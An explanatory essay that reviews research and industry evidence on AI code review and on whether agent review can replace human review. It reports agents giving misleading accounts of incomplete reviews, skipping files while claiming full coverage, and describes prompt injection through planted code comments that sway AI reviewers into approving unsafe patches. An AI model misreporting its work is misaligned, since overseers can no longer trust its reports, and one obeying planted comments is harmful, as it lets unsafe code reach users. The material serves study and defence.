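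### Reviews that skip files

A reviewer can also miss a bug because it never opened the file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to measure how often this happens and whether the agent discloses it. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios. Three involved code: a security audit, a check of server settings and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two involved planning documents and mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough to fit in the model's context window.

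The researchers planted defects in the files and used the record of each run to see what the agent had read. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one assigned file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the unopened files (27.5%).

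| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and said so | 76.8% |

When AI reviewers falsely claimed a complete review, they missed defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. They missed defects even more often when they disclosed that their review was incomplete, though users then knew that it had gaps. That rate was higher partly because many of these runs came from the proof scenario, where the defects were harder to find.

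Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. When an agent had seen every line needed to recognise a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it hadn't. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent opened every file, it still read less than half of the lines.

Newer and larger models did not reliably produce more honest reports. GPT-5.6 Luna's reports were misleading in 96.2% of its incomplete runs, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 59.0%. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to divide the work among helper agents. The agents then opened every file in more of the runs, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

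These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary pull request, where the reviewer receives a short list of changed lines. The researchers designed the scenarios to require thorough reading across many files, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the comparison between models less fair. For a large review, a team can have an ordinary program compare the assigned files with those in the agent's log, rather than rely on the agent's account.

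### How many comments developers act on

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python projects. They counted how often someone on the project had marked the comment thread as resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
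| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it finds bugs better. Its resolved comments were more often about other ways to write the code or about documentation, while almost nine in ten of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned missing or faulty behaviour. Developers may accept a small documentation fix more readily than a claim that the program is wrong.

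Developers can close a thread without changing the code, and they can leave one open after accepting the advice. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions. Developers accepted the advice in 114 of them, explained in 112 that they had written the code that way on purpose, and said in 67 that the reviewer was wrong. One reviewer warned about an input problem that the code already handled four lines earlier. The 470 discussions include only comments that drew a reply, and about 93% of unresolved comments drew none.

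Other studies report much lower acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which 60% to 70% of AI review comments remained unresolved, and Farrag cites a study of another reviewer, CodeRabbit, in which developers rejected most comments. Because the projects, tools and definitions differ so much, no single acceptance rate can be used as a measure of precision.

A comment's success also depends on its form. Cynthia and colleagues found that comments were most likely to succeed when they included a code change that the developer could apply directly on GitHub, while long and complex comments did worse. The included change may make the comment more convincing or just easier to accept.

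## Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

A reviewer can be useful even if it is the same model as the writer. In the most direct comparison so far, review by the writer's own model produced most of the gain that review by a different model did. The different model was also the stronger programmer, which may explain the rest of the gain. When several models share a mistake, a decisive test is more likely to expose it than another review.

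### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). In practice, different models often miss the same faults. These correlated errors make a second reviewer less useful than its accuracy alone suggests.

If each check misses a fault with probability *m* and their misses have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss it is

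*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The *m*² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. When *r* is 1, the two checks miss exactly the same faults. With *m* = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

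Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form for checks with different miss rates, *p* and *q*:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

A different model isn't necessarily a better second reviewer. If the first reviewer misses 20% of faults, adding a second that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 12% undetected. Adding one that misses 40%, with a correlation of only 0.2, also leaves about 12%, because its greater independence only makes up for its lower accuracy.

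A team can estimate the correlation by planting known faults. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 faults, and 12 of those are the same faults, then *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The formula leaves out false rejections, which usually become more common if either reviewer can block a change.

A team can make a reviewer more independent of the writer in four main ways. It can use another model, whose training may have left it with different weaknesses. It can start a fresh conversation, so that the reviewer doesn't see the writer's reasoning. It can give the reviewer different information, such as a supplier's price list that the writer never saw. Or it can run the code. If the team changes only the model, the reviewer still sees the writer's reasoning, has the same information and doesn't run the code. It may then misread an ambiguous request just as the writer did, and a test based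 on that request may contain the same mistake.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. This works best if the versions fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI. In the original, 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures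 were independent. Later work by the original team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations.

The coding agents did much the same. Out of 69 attempts with five agent tools, 48 programs passed the initial tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

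Using a different tool helped only a little. When two programs from the same tool both had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of cases, compared with 55% for programs from different tools.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, and voting is particularly effective when only one member of a group is bad. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs made the same mistake.

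In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting, using 12 models and 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs from mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Overall, though, voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 88% to 91%, and failures overlapped even more on edge cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

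These experiments compare models as writers. A model that would have made a mistake itself seems likely to overlook it in review, but the results don't measure that directly.

### Do models from different companies share fewer errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

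In code experiments, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Neither included the newest coding models, so it's hard to predict from them how much the failures of today's best models overlap.

Lowering the correlation between two models' errors may make little practical difference. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families judging true and false statements. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type,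 the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The general formula explains this, because the overlap depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A team would learn more by testing its own pair of reviewers than by checking which companies made them. The statements were short factual claims, not code, so the percentages don't carry over to code review.

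Coding agents also struggle with many of the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten agents attempted 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the one before. On their first attempts, all ten agents failed on about 45 of the chains (16%). If the agents had failed independently, the expected number would have been less than one. Some requests were probably hard, and the agents may have failed on them in different ways. These shared failures would still matter for review, because a reviewer is least likely to help with a request it could not have handled itself.

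### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, directly tested whether the choice of reviewer matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, and each then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. After a single review, it wrote a final program, either the original draft or a corrected version, which was then scored on hidden tests.

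| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.312 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.443 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.389 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.382 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts significantly worse, though this result was only narrowly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude's reviews of its own drafts made no net difference.

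With Claude reviewing its work, GPT-5.5 solved 21 more problems than it did without review, raising its score from 71.6% to 89.7%. When it reviewed its own work, it solved 15 more than without review, so most of the improvement didn't require a second model. The difference of six problems is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The scores also varied more with the reviewer than with the writer. When Claude reviewed, the final programs solved about 90% of the problems whichever model had written the draft, close to Claude's score alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed, they solved 83% to 85%. This pattern would be expected if the reviewers were partly solving each problem again, which the set-up encouraged by having them write the final program.

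Reviewer strength could therefore explain the result without any benefit from diversity. Claude writing alone solved two more problems than the combination of GPT-5.5 and Claude, at about half the cost. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment would need two models that write code equally well but make different mistakes.

The experiment also doesn't show that one order is better than the other. The pair solved 104 problems with GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing, and 96 with the roles swapped, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each order did differ significantly from its own writer working alone.

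Xiang and colleagues compare their results with *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, a 2023 study by Olausson and colleagues that used Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Models that repaired their own programs made only modest gains, because their feedback on their own code was poor. The gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code, and human feedback worked much better than a model's own. GPT-5.5's 13-point gain from reviewing itself is larger than those early results would suggest, but both studies fit the idea that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

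### When the review causes the failure

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs (12%), while Claude broke 5 of GPT-5.5's 83 (6%). GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten faulty drafts, so GPT-5.5 scored lower as Claude's reviewer only because it broke more working programs.

In one case, Claude's program found medians correctly with a sorted list, but GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure and the new program failed. While reviewing its own work on another problem, GPT-5.5 deleted a check that protected an edge case. In another case, Claude fixed one of GPT-5.5's programs by removing formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading it, a change that an ordinary program could have made without any deep understanding of the code.

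Whether a review helps depends on how good the drafts already are. Suppose a share *p* of drafts is correct, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the faulty ones and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. The change in the success rate is

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts and broke 6% of the working ones. At those rates, its reviews would stop helping once about 93% of the drafts were correct. That threshold is probably lower in practice, because the faults that remain in a better writer's code tend to be harder to fix.

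Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide, before writing any code, whether the draft needs a change. Their set-up had no such step, which may have encouraged needless rewrites. Reviews might cause fewer failures in a loop where the reviewer only comments and the writer can run tests.

### What a fresh conversation can do

GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts show that a model can find many of its own mistakes when it has no memory of writing the code. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured within a single conversation suggests that this lack of memory matters. They found a more dangerous form of the bias in a security test, where they planted comments in the code instructing a model to do something unsafe and kept the patches that followed those instructions. In one set-up, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it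 as their own work. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was much weaker when another model or a person had written the code. A team that tests its reviewer on existing patches from other sources may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge code it has just written itself.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the related claim that models flag an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the error word for word as a message from the user, a tool result or a stored memory.

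In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the error in at least one of these outside sources significantly raised the share of runs in which the model named and rejected it. In those ten, the best source raised the share by 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the errors in its own maths reasoning, but flagged 87% of them when they also appeared as a stored memory. In a further test with another model, repeating the error inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the effect didn't come only from drawing attention to the error.

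However, the models' final answers hardly improved. They had often worked out the right value already without mentioning the mistake. That may be enough for a maths problem, but a code reviewer has to name the fault so that someone can fix it. The experiment also used only 30 maths or logic tasks per combination. All were chosen because the model had failed to correct itself without a prompt, so the gains in ordinary code review are likely to be smaller.

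Even so, both studies support presenting the code to the reviewer as new material, and the simplest way to do that is to start a new conversation.

### More than 80 agents and one test

Starting a fresh conversation can't remove an assumption that every copy of a model shares. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an example from a month-long search for defects in which one person directed many AI agents. The agents reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle is a weakness that can let an attacker gradually work out the contents of an encrypted message by sending altered messages and watching for differences in how the program responds.

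Ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one from a stronger model tier, all confirmed it. According to Agarwal, more than 80 agents endorsed it in total. Then another agent, with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe, and the weakness did not exist.

The agents had all assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an attacker's altered message that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key. That key then fails a later check, and the result looks the same as invalid padding. Adding more reviewers with the same assumption could not have exposed the error. In the formula's terms, their correlation on this case was close to 1.

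Agents can also agree to dismiss a real fault. Agents reviewing Little CMS, a colour-management library, unanimously rejected a possible vulnerability because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, because it had been told to look for other ways to trigger the fault. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number.

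The project also provides some evidence for using another model. In libfuse, a file-system library, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved. It also found three bugs that they had missed, even though Agarwal had run additional Claude agents on the same code. Across the whole project, however, review by another model family eliminated only about five of the roughly 135 rejected findings. This review came last, after earlier stages had removed most of the false reports, so the low number doesn't show that it was useless.

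These are case studies from one operator who changed the method along the way, so they can't show how much each step contributed. They also show that a test can mislead if it doesn't measure the program under review. One test for a leak in another encryption library, wolfSSL, detected a calculation that the test itself had made, and so appeared to confirm a leak that the library didn't have.

### Giving the reviewer facts it can check

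In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the reviewers the same and changed the information they received. One example comes from Django, where a certain kind of database filter had to reject anything other than `True` or `False`. The agent's patch checked whether the value was `not in (True, False)`. Python treats `1` as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepts the number 1. This bug is easy to miss when reading the code, but running the code on that input reveals it immediately.

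Six reviewer models judged 122 submissions by GPT-5.4, 90 of which were wrong. In one condition, they received an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions. In the other, they received the benchmark's official test results.

| Reviewer | Wrong submissions caught: summary | Wrong submissions caught: test results | Correct ones rejected: summary | Correct ones rejected: test results |
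|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

When given test results, five of the six models improved on both measures, and even the smallest made almost no mistakes. Larger models were not consistently better. But the same tests had determined which submissions counted as correct, so the reviewers only had to read the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these results as an upper limit. In another set of correct patches, some small models said that the tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. If a test result is clear, an ordinary program can apply it more reliably than a model.

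Without official tests, the results were much worse. A system that generated its own tests, and kept only those that failed on the old code, caught 76% of wrong submissions but rejected 66% of correct ones. Patches that failed their generated test were wrong 82% of the time. Only 30% of those that passed were correct, about the same as the rate for all submissions that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Most of the false rejections came from the system's last step, which sent undecided cases to Llama 3.1 8B, so a stronger reviewer might have rejected fewer correct submissions.

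A strong reviewer that can run code may still not find a decisive test. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let three Claude 5.5 models run commands and write their own tests while reviewing 90 Django patches. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter checks. The table shows the share of those 55 that each model accepted at two settings for how much work it does before answering.

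| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort from the same model therefore also improved its reviews, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Even so, every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 patches the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The experiment had no reviewers from other companies, so it can't show whether one would have caught more. Letting reviewers write their own tests is also risky because, as Farrag notes, such tests can reject correct programs.

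A reliable outside check can help even if it gives little detail. When *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* asked models whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. The researchers then used hidden tests to tell agents when a request had failed, without saying why, and gave them one chance to repair it. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. When the message also named the failing test, agents repaired between a quarter and a half of their mistakes, compared with between a tenth and a third without it. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test.

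## Can the loops take the place of human review?

Some teams already merge low-risk changes that no person has read, and even people who want to keep human review accept this for some code. The disagreement is over how much code should be merged this way. Field data are of limited use here, because much of the best evidence comes from companies where people still check what agents write.

### Agents mostly review alongside people

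LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders …*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck.

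Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, according to 82% of respondents. These reviews may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so the rest would struggle to tell whether dropping human review had made their software worse.

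In public code, by contrast, most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no human review at all, according to research by Khazanchi and colleagues cited in Vaughan (2026). GitHub hosts many personal projects with nobody else to review the code, which probably explains part of the difference. Vaughan also cites a study of a company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. According to that study, the number of reviews is no longer a reliable sign of human oversight once automation dominates, because a bot may have written them.

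Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help developers keep up with pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company. Developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, which would hide a benefit. The strategies developers found most useful were more organisational support for reviewing, more checking of their own code before submitting it, and a focus on the most important concerns.

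### How Cloudflare's reviewers work

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its review system in unusual detail in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The company says every pull request first goes through an ordinary program that removes what it treats as noise, including most generated code and lock files, which record the exact version of each outside package a project uses. The program keeps generated database migrations because they can change how the company stores its data.

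A second program then sets how many agents review the change. The table shows its rules and 30 days of results from March and April 2026.

| Tier | Which changes | Agents | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, and any change to security-related files | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

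In a full review, up to seven specialists work in parallel. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, company engineering rules, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Each specialist is told what to look for and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, because without them developers get too many speculative warnings and learn to ignore them all.

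The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion, and pass it to a coordinator that runs on a stronger model. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative or wrong, checking the source code when a finding is uncertain. Following fixed rules, it then approves a change that has only suggestions or an isolated warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings point to a wider risk, and blocks the merge if any finding is critical.

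People can overrule the system. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", it approves the change regardless of what the agents found. An engineer can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, and the system will treat it as resolved. Anthropic was more cautious with its own product, and says the product's findings don't approve or block a pull request.

Over the 30 days, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a first human review. Each review cost $1.19 on average. At 2.7 reviews per pull request, that came to about $3.25 per pull request and roughly $156,000 for the month.

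The agents produced 159,103 findings, but the number of separate problems is smaller, because the system reviews a change again when an engineer pushes new commits and repeats every finding that remains unfixed. Engineers used "break glass" on only 0.6% of pull requests, which suggests that the system rarely gets in their way. This low rate doesn't show that the findings were right, because an engineer can dismiss a false alarm with a reply or make the requested edit anyway. Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive but gives no figure, and doesn't report how many bugs the system missed.

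The tiers also reflect a change's size better than its risk. Changing `>` to `>=` in the online shop's `shipping_fee` function alters one line, so it would count as trivial unless the file's path looked security-related. Yet a mistake in that line could overcharge customers on every order of exactly 50 euros.

Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. The agents often lack information about why engineers designed the software a certain way, and they can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated. They also miss some bugs that appear only when two operations happen to run in a particular order.

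### What happened at firms that adopted coding agents

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares how firms changed after adopting coding agents with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

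In November, Chen and Stratton updated the paper with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting agents in both versions. The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary. All the November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

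| Measure | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. The average pull request didn't grow significantly, so longer patches can't easily explain the increase. Agents' drafts may need more fixing, or firms may have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that a company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

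The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff takes this to mean that human reviewers are catching the extra faults in agent code and sending it back. That would explain the result, but so would agent code having no extra faults. Bug reports also don't measure outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

The study gives little information about what would happen if agents took over reviewing. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool, but those tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

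Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code written and software finished. They estimate that successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in the rest of the process. These include review, but also deciding what to build and preparing it for release, so faster review alone might not close the gap.

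Less evidence exists on what happens to agent code after it is merged. In one comparison of five coding agents in open-source projects, agent code was later rewritten and deleted more than human code. Developers rewrite code for many reasons, so this difference doesn't measure how often the code was faulty.

### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell tools for developers report much larger effects, in both directions. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which he notes sells into this market. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Accounts of the defect data differ. Osmani says the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%, while Vaughan says a Faros study of the same size found 9% more bugs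 per developer. Neither figure is a safe basis for a decision until someone explains the difference.

Sellers of AI review report improvements. Jellyfish says its own developers more than doubled their output after adopting Bugbot, an AI reviewer, with 39% fewer change requests and 20% fewer bugs per developer. But this is one company's before-and-after comparison, and other tools may have improved over the same period. Atlassian says its reviewer cut the time pull requests take by 30.8%, but that figure doesn't show whether more faults got through.

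Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* reports weaker results from other companies. People responded to 56% of the agents' reviews, and only 18% of the reviews seemed to lead to a change in the code. A low rate can mean that the code was already fine, but it makes it harder to believe that review alone doubled output.

### Monperrus's case for ending mandatory human review

The first of Monperrus's three claims is that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. He takes four goals from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. An agent can compare a patch with the full test suite and the history of each function, and it doesn't get tired. It can also write an explanation for anyone who needs one.

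The claim is strongest for style, where automatic tools already did much of the checking. On defects, the evidence supports using both agents and people. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best model found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging, but it missed a fifth of those that people had caught before merging. Monperrus gives no separate argument for the fourth goal, team awareness. He accepts that teams would lose some of the informal conversations in which they share knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead.

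The second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Monperrus argues that reviewers can't keep up and end up approving code because it looks right. The Harvard study supports the claim that reviewers can't keep up, since review times rose sharply. But reviewers at the firms it covers took longer and asked for more changes, which doesn't support the claim that they approve code because it looks right. Woodruff had argued that most teams end up approving code without real scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the study.

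The third claim is that human review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and often wait more than a day for useful feedback on their own. Monperrus argues that as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find, while an hour of a reviewer's time costs the same.

He doesn't estimate where the balance lies, but it is possible to sketch the calculation. If a human review costs *c*, has a probability *q* of catching a fault that all the automatic checks missed, and that fault would have cost *L*, the review pays for itself when

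*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 32 in every 1,000 changes the agents approve are faulty, as in the earlier example of a reviewer that misses 28.1% of bugs, and a person would catch half of them. Then *q* is 0.016. If a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time, costing $50, it is worthwhile when the average fault would cost more than $3,125. By that standard, Monperrus would be right about many small internal tools but not about a payment system. The result depends heavily on *q*, which nobody has measured well.

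Even Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He would also have people step in whenever an agent reported that it was unsure.

### His answers to the main objections

One objection is that agents miss faults and approve the code anyway. Monperrus suggests running several independent agents, requiring them all to agree before a merge, and training them to say when they don't know. Extra reviewers will catch some faults, but they can also agree and be wrong. In one case, 80 agents endorsed a weakness in OpenSSL that didn't exist.

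His plan to call in a person when an agent is unsure works only if agents are unsure when they are wrong, so a mistake that every agent makes with confidence would never reach a person. Rules based on the change itself, such as having an engineer review every edit to the payment code, don't depend on the agents' confidence.

Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. For security approval, he recommends the strongest specialised security models. This could help with known types of vulnerability, but it doesn't help when the writer and the reviewer both misread a request.

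Someone can also plant text in the code to sway an AI reviewer. They might add a comment falsely claiming that the security team has already approved a function and that reviewers should skip it. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack that doesn't exist for human reviewers, and acknowledges that no defence fully solves it. People can fall for a false claim of approval too, but an attacker can test a trick on an AI reviewer hundreds of times before submitting it, which they can't do with a human colleague.

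Cloudflare's system already defends against one version of the attack by removing certain markup tags from text that engineers submit, so that a pull request's description can't be mistaken for another part of the coordinator's instructions. This filter alone wouldn't stop the false comment about the security team, because that comment is plain English and contains no such tags.

Monperrus replies that line-by-line review was never the right place to deal with architecture and ethics. He would move architecture to design documents and separate reviews, and ethical questions to the requirements stage and to monitoring after release. This is reasonable for problems people can foresee, but an agent can make a design decision while writing the patch, after the team has finished discussing the requirements.

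### What people add

Osmani's strongest argument for keeping people involved is that a reviewer model checks the code it is given and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose a discount code reduces an order from 55 euros to 48, below the shop's minimum for free shipping, and the shop's policy doesn't specify whether the order still ships for free. An agent could pick either rule, write tests for it, and pass review. A colleague who has dealt with customers' complaints might realise that somebody needs to decide. But people can miss such gaps too, and no study here measures how often a human reviewer finds one.

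Reviewers also need to know what the author was trying to do. A colleague can ask a person about the reasoning behind their code, but an agent's reasoning often disappears once the patch is ready. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani suggests fixing this by having agents attach a record of what they tried to do and which options they rejected. Coding agents sometimes misreport their work, so the reviewer would still have to check that record against the patch.

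Beck, writing about working with an AI agent, sees two remaining purposes for review. One is to check that the change does what he intended, and the other is to keep the code's structure simple enough for him and the agent to keep changing it. Tests can pass for a long time while that structure gets worse, so a team might notice the damage only when new changes become slow and risky.

Review also spreads knowledge through a team. Greiler observes in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that when a developer delegates work to an agent, much of the first review moves into the exchange between the developer and the agent. Teammates may then learn little about the change. In the November version of the Harvard study, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. If they learned it partly by reading each other's changes, a team that stops reviewing routine code may later have fewer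 people who can judge risky changes. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and it could take years to show up in the data.

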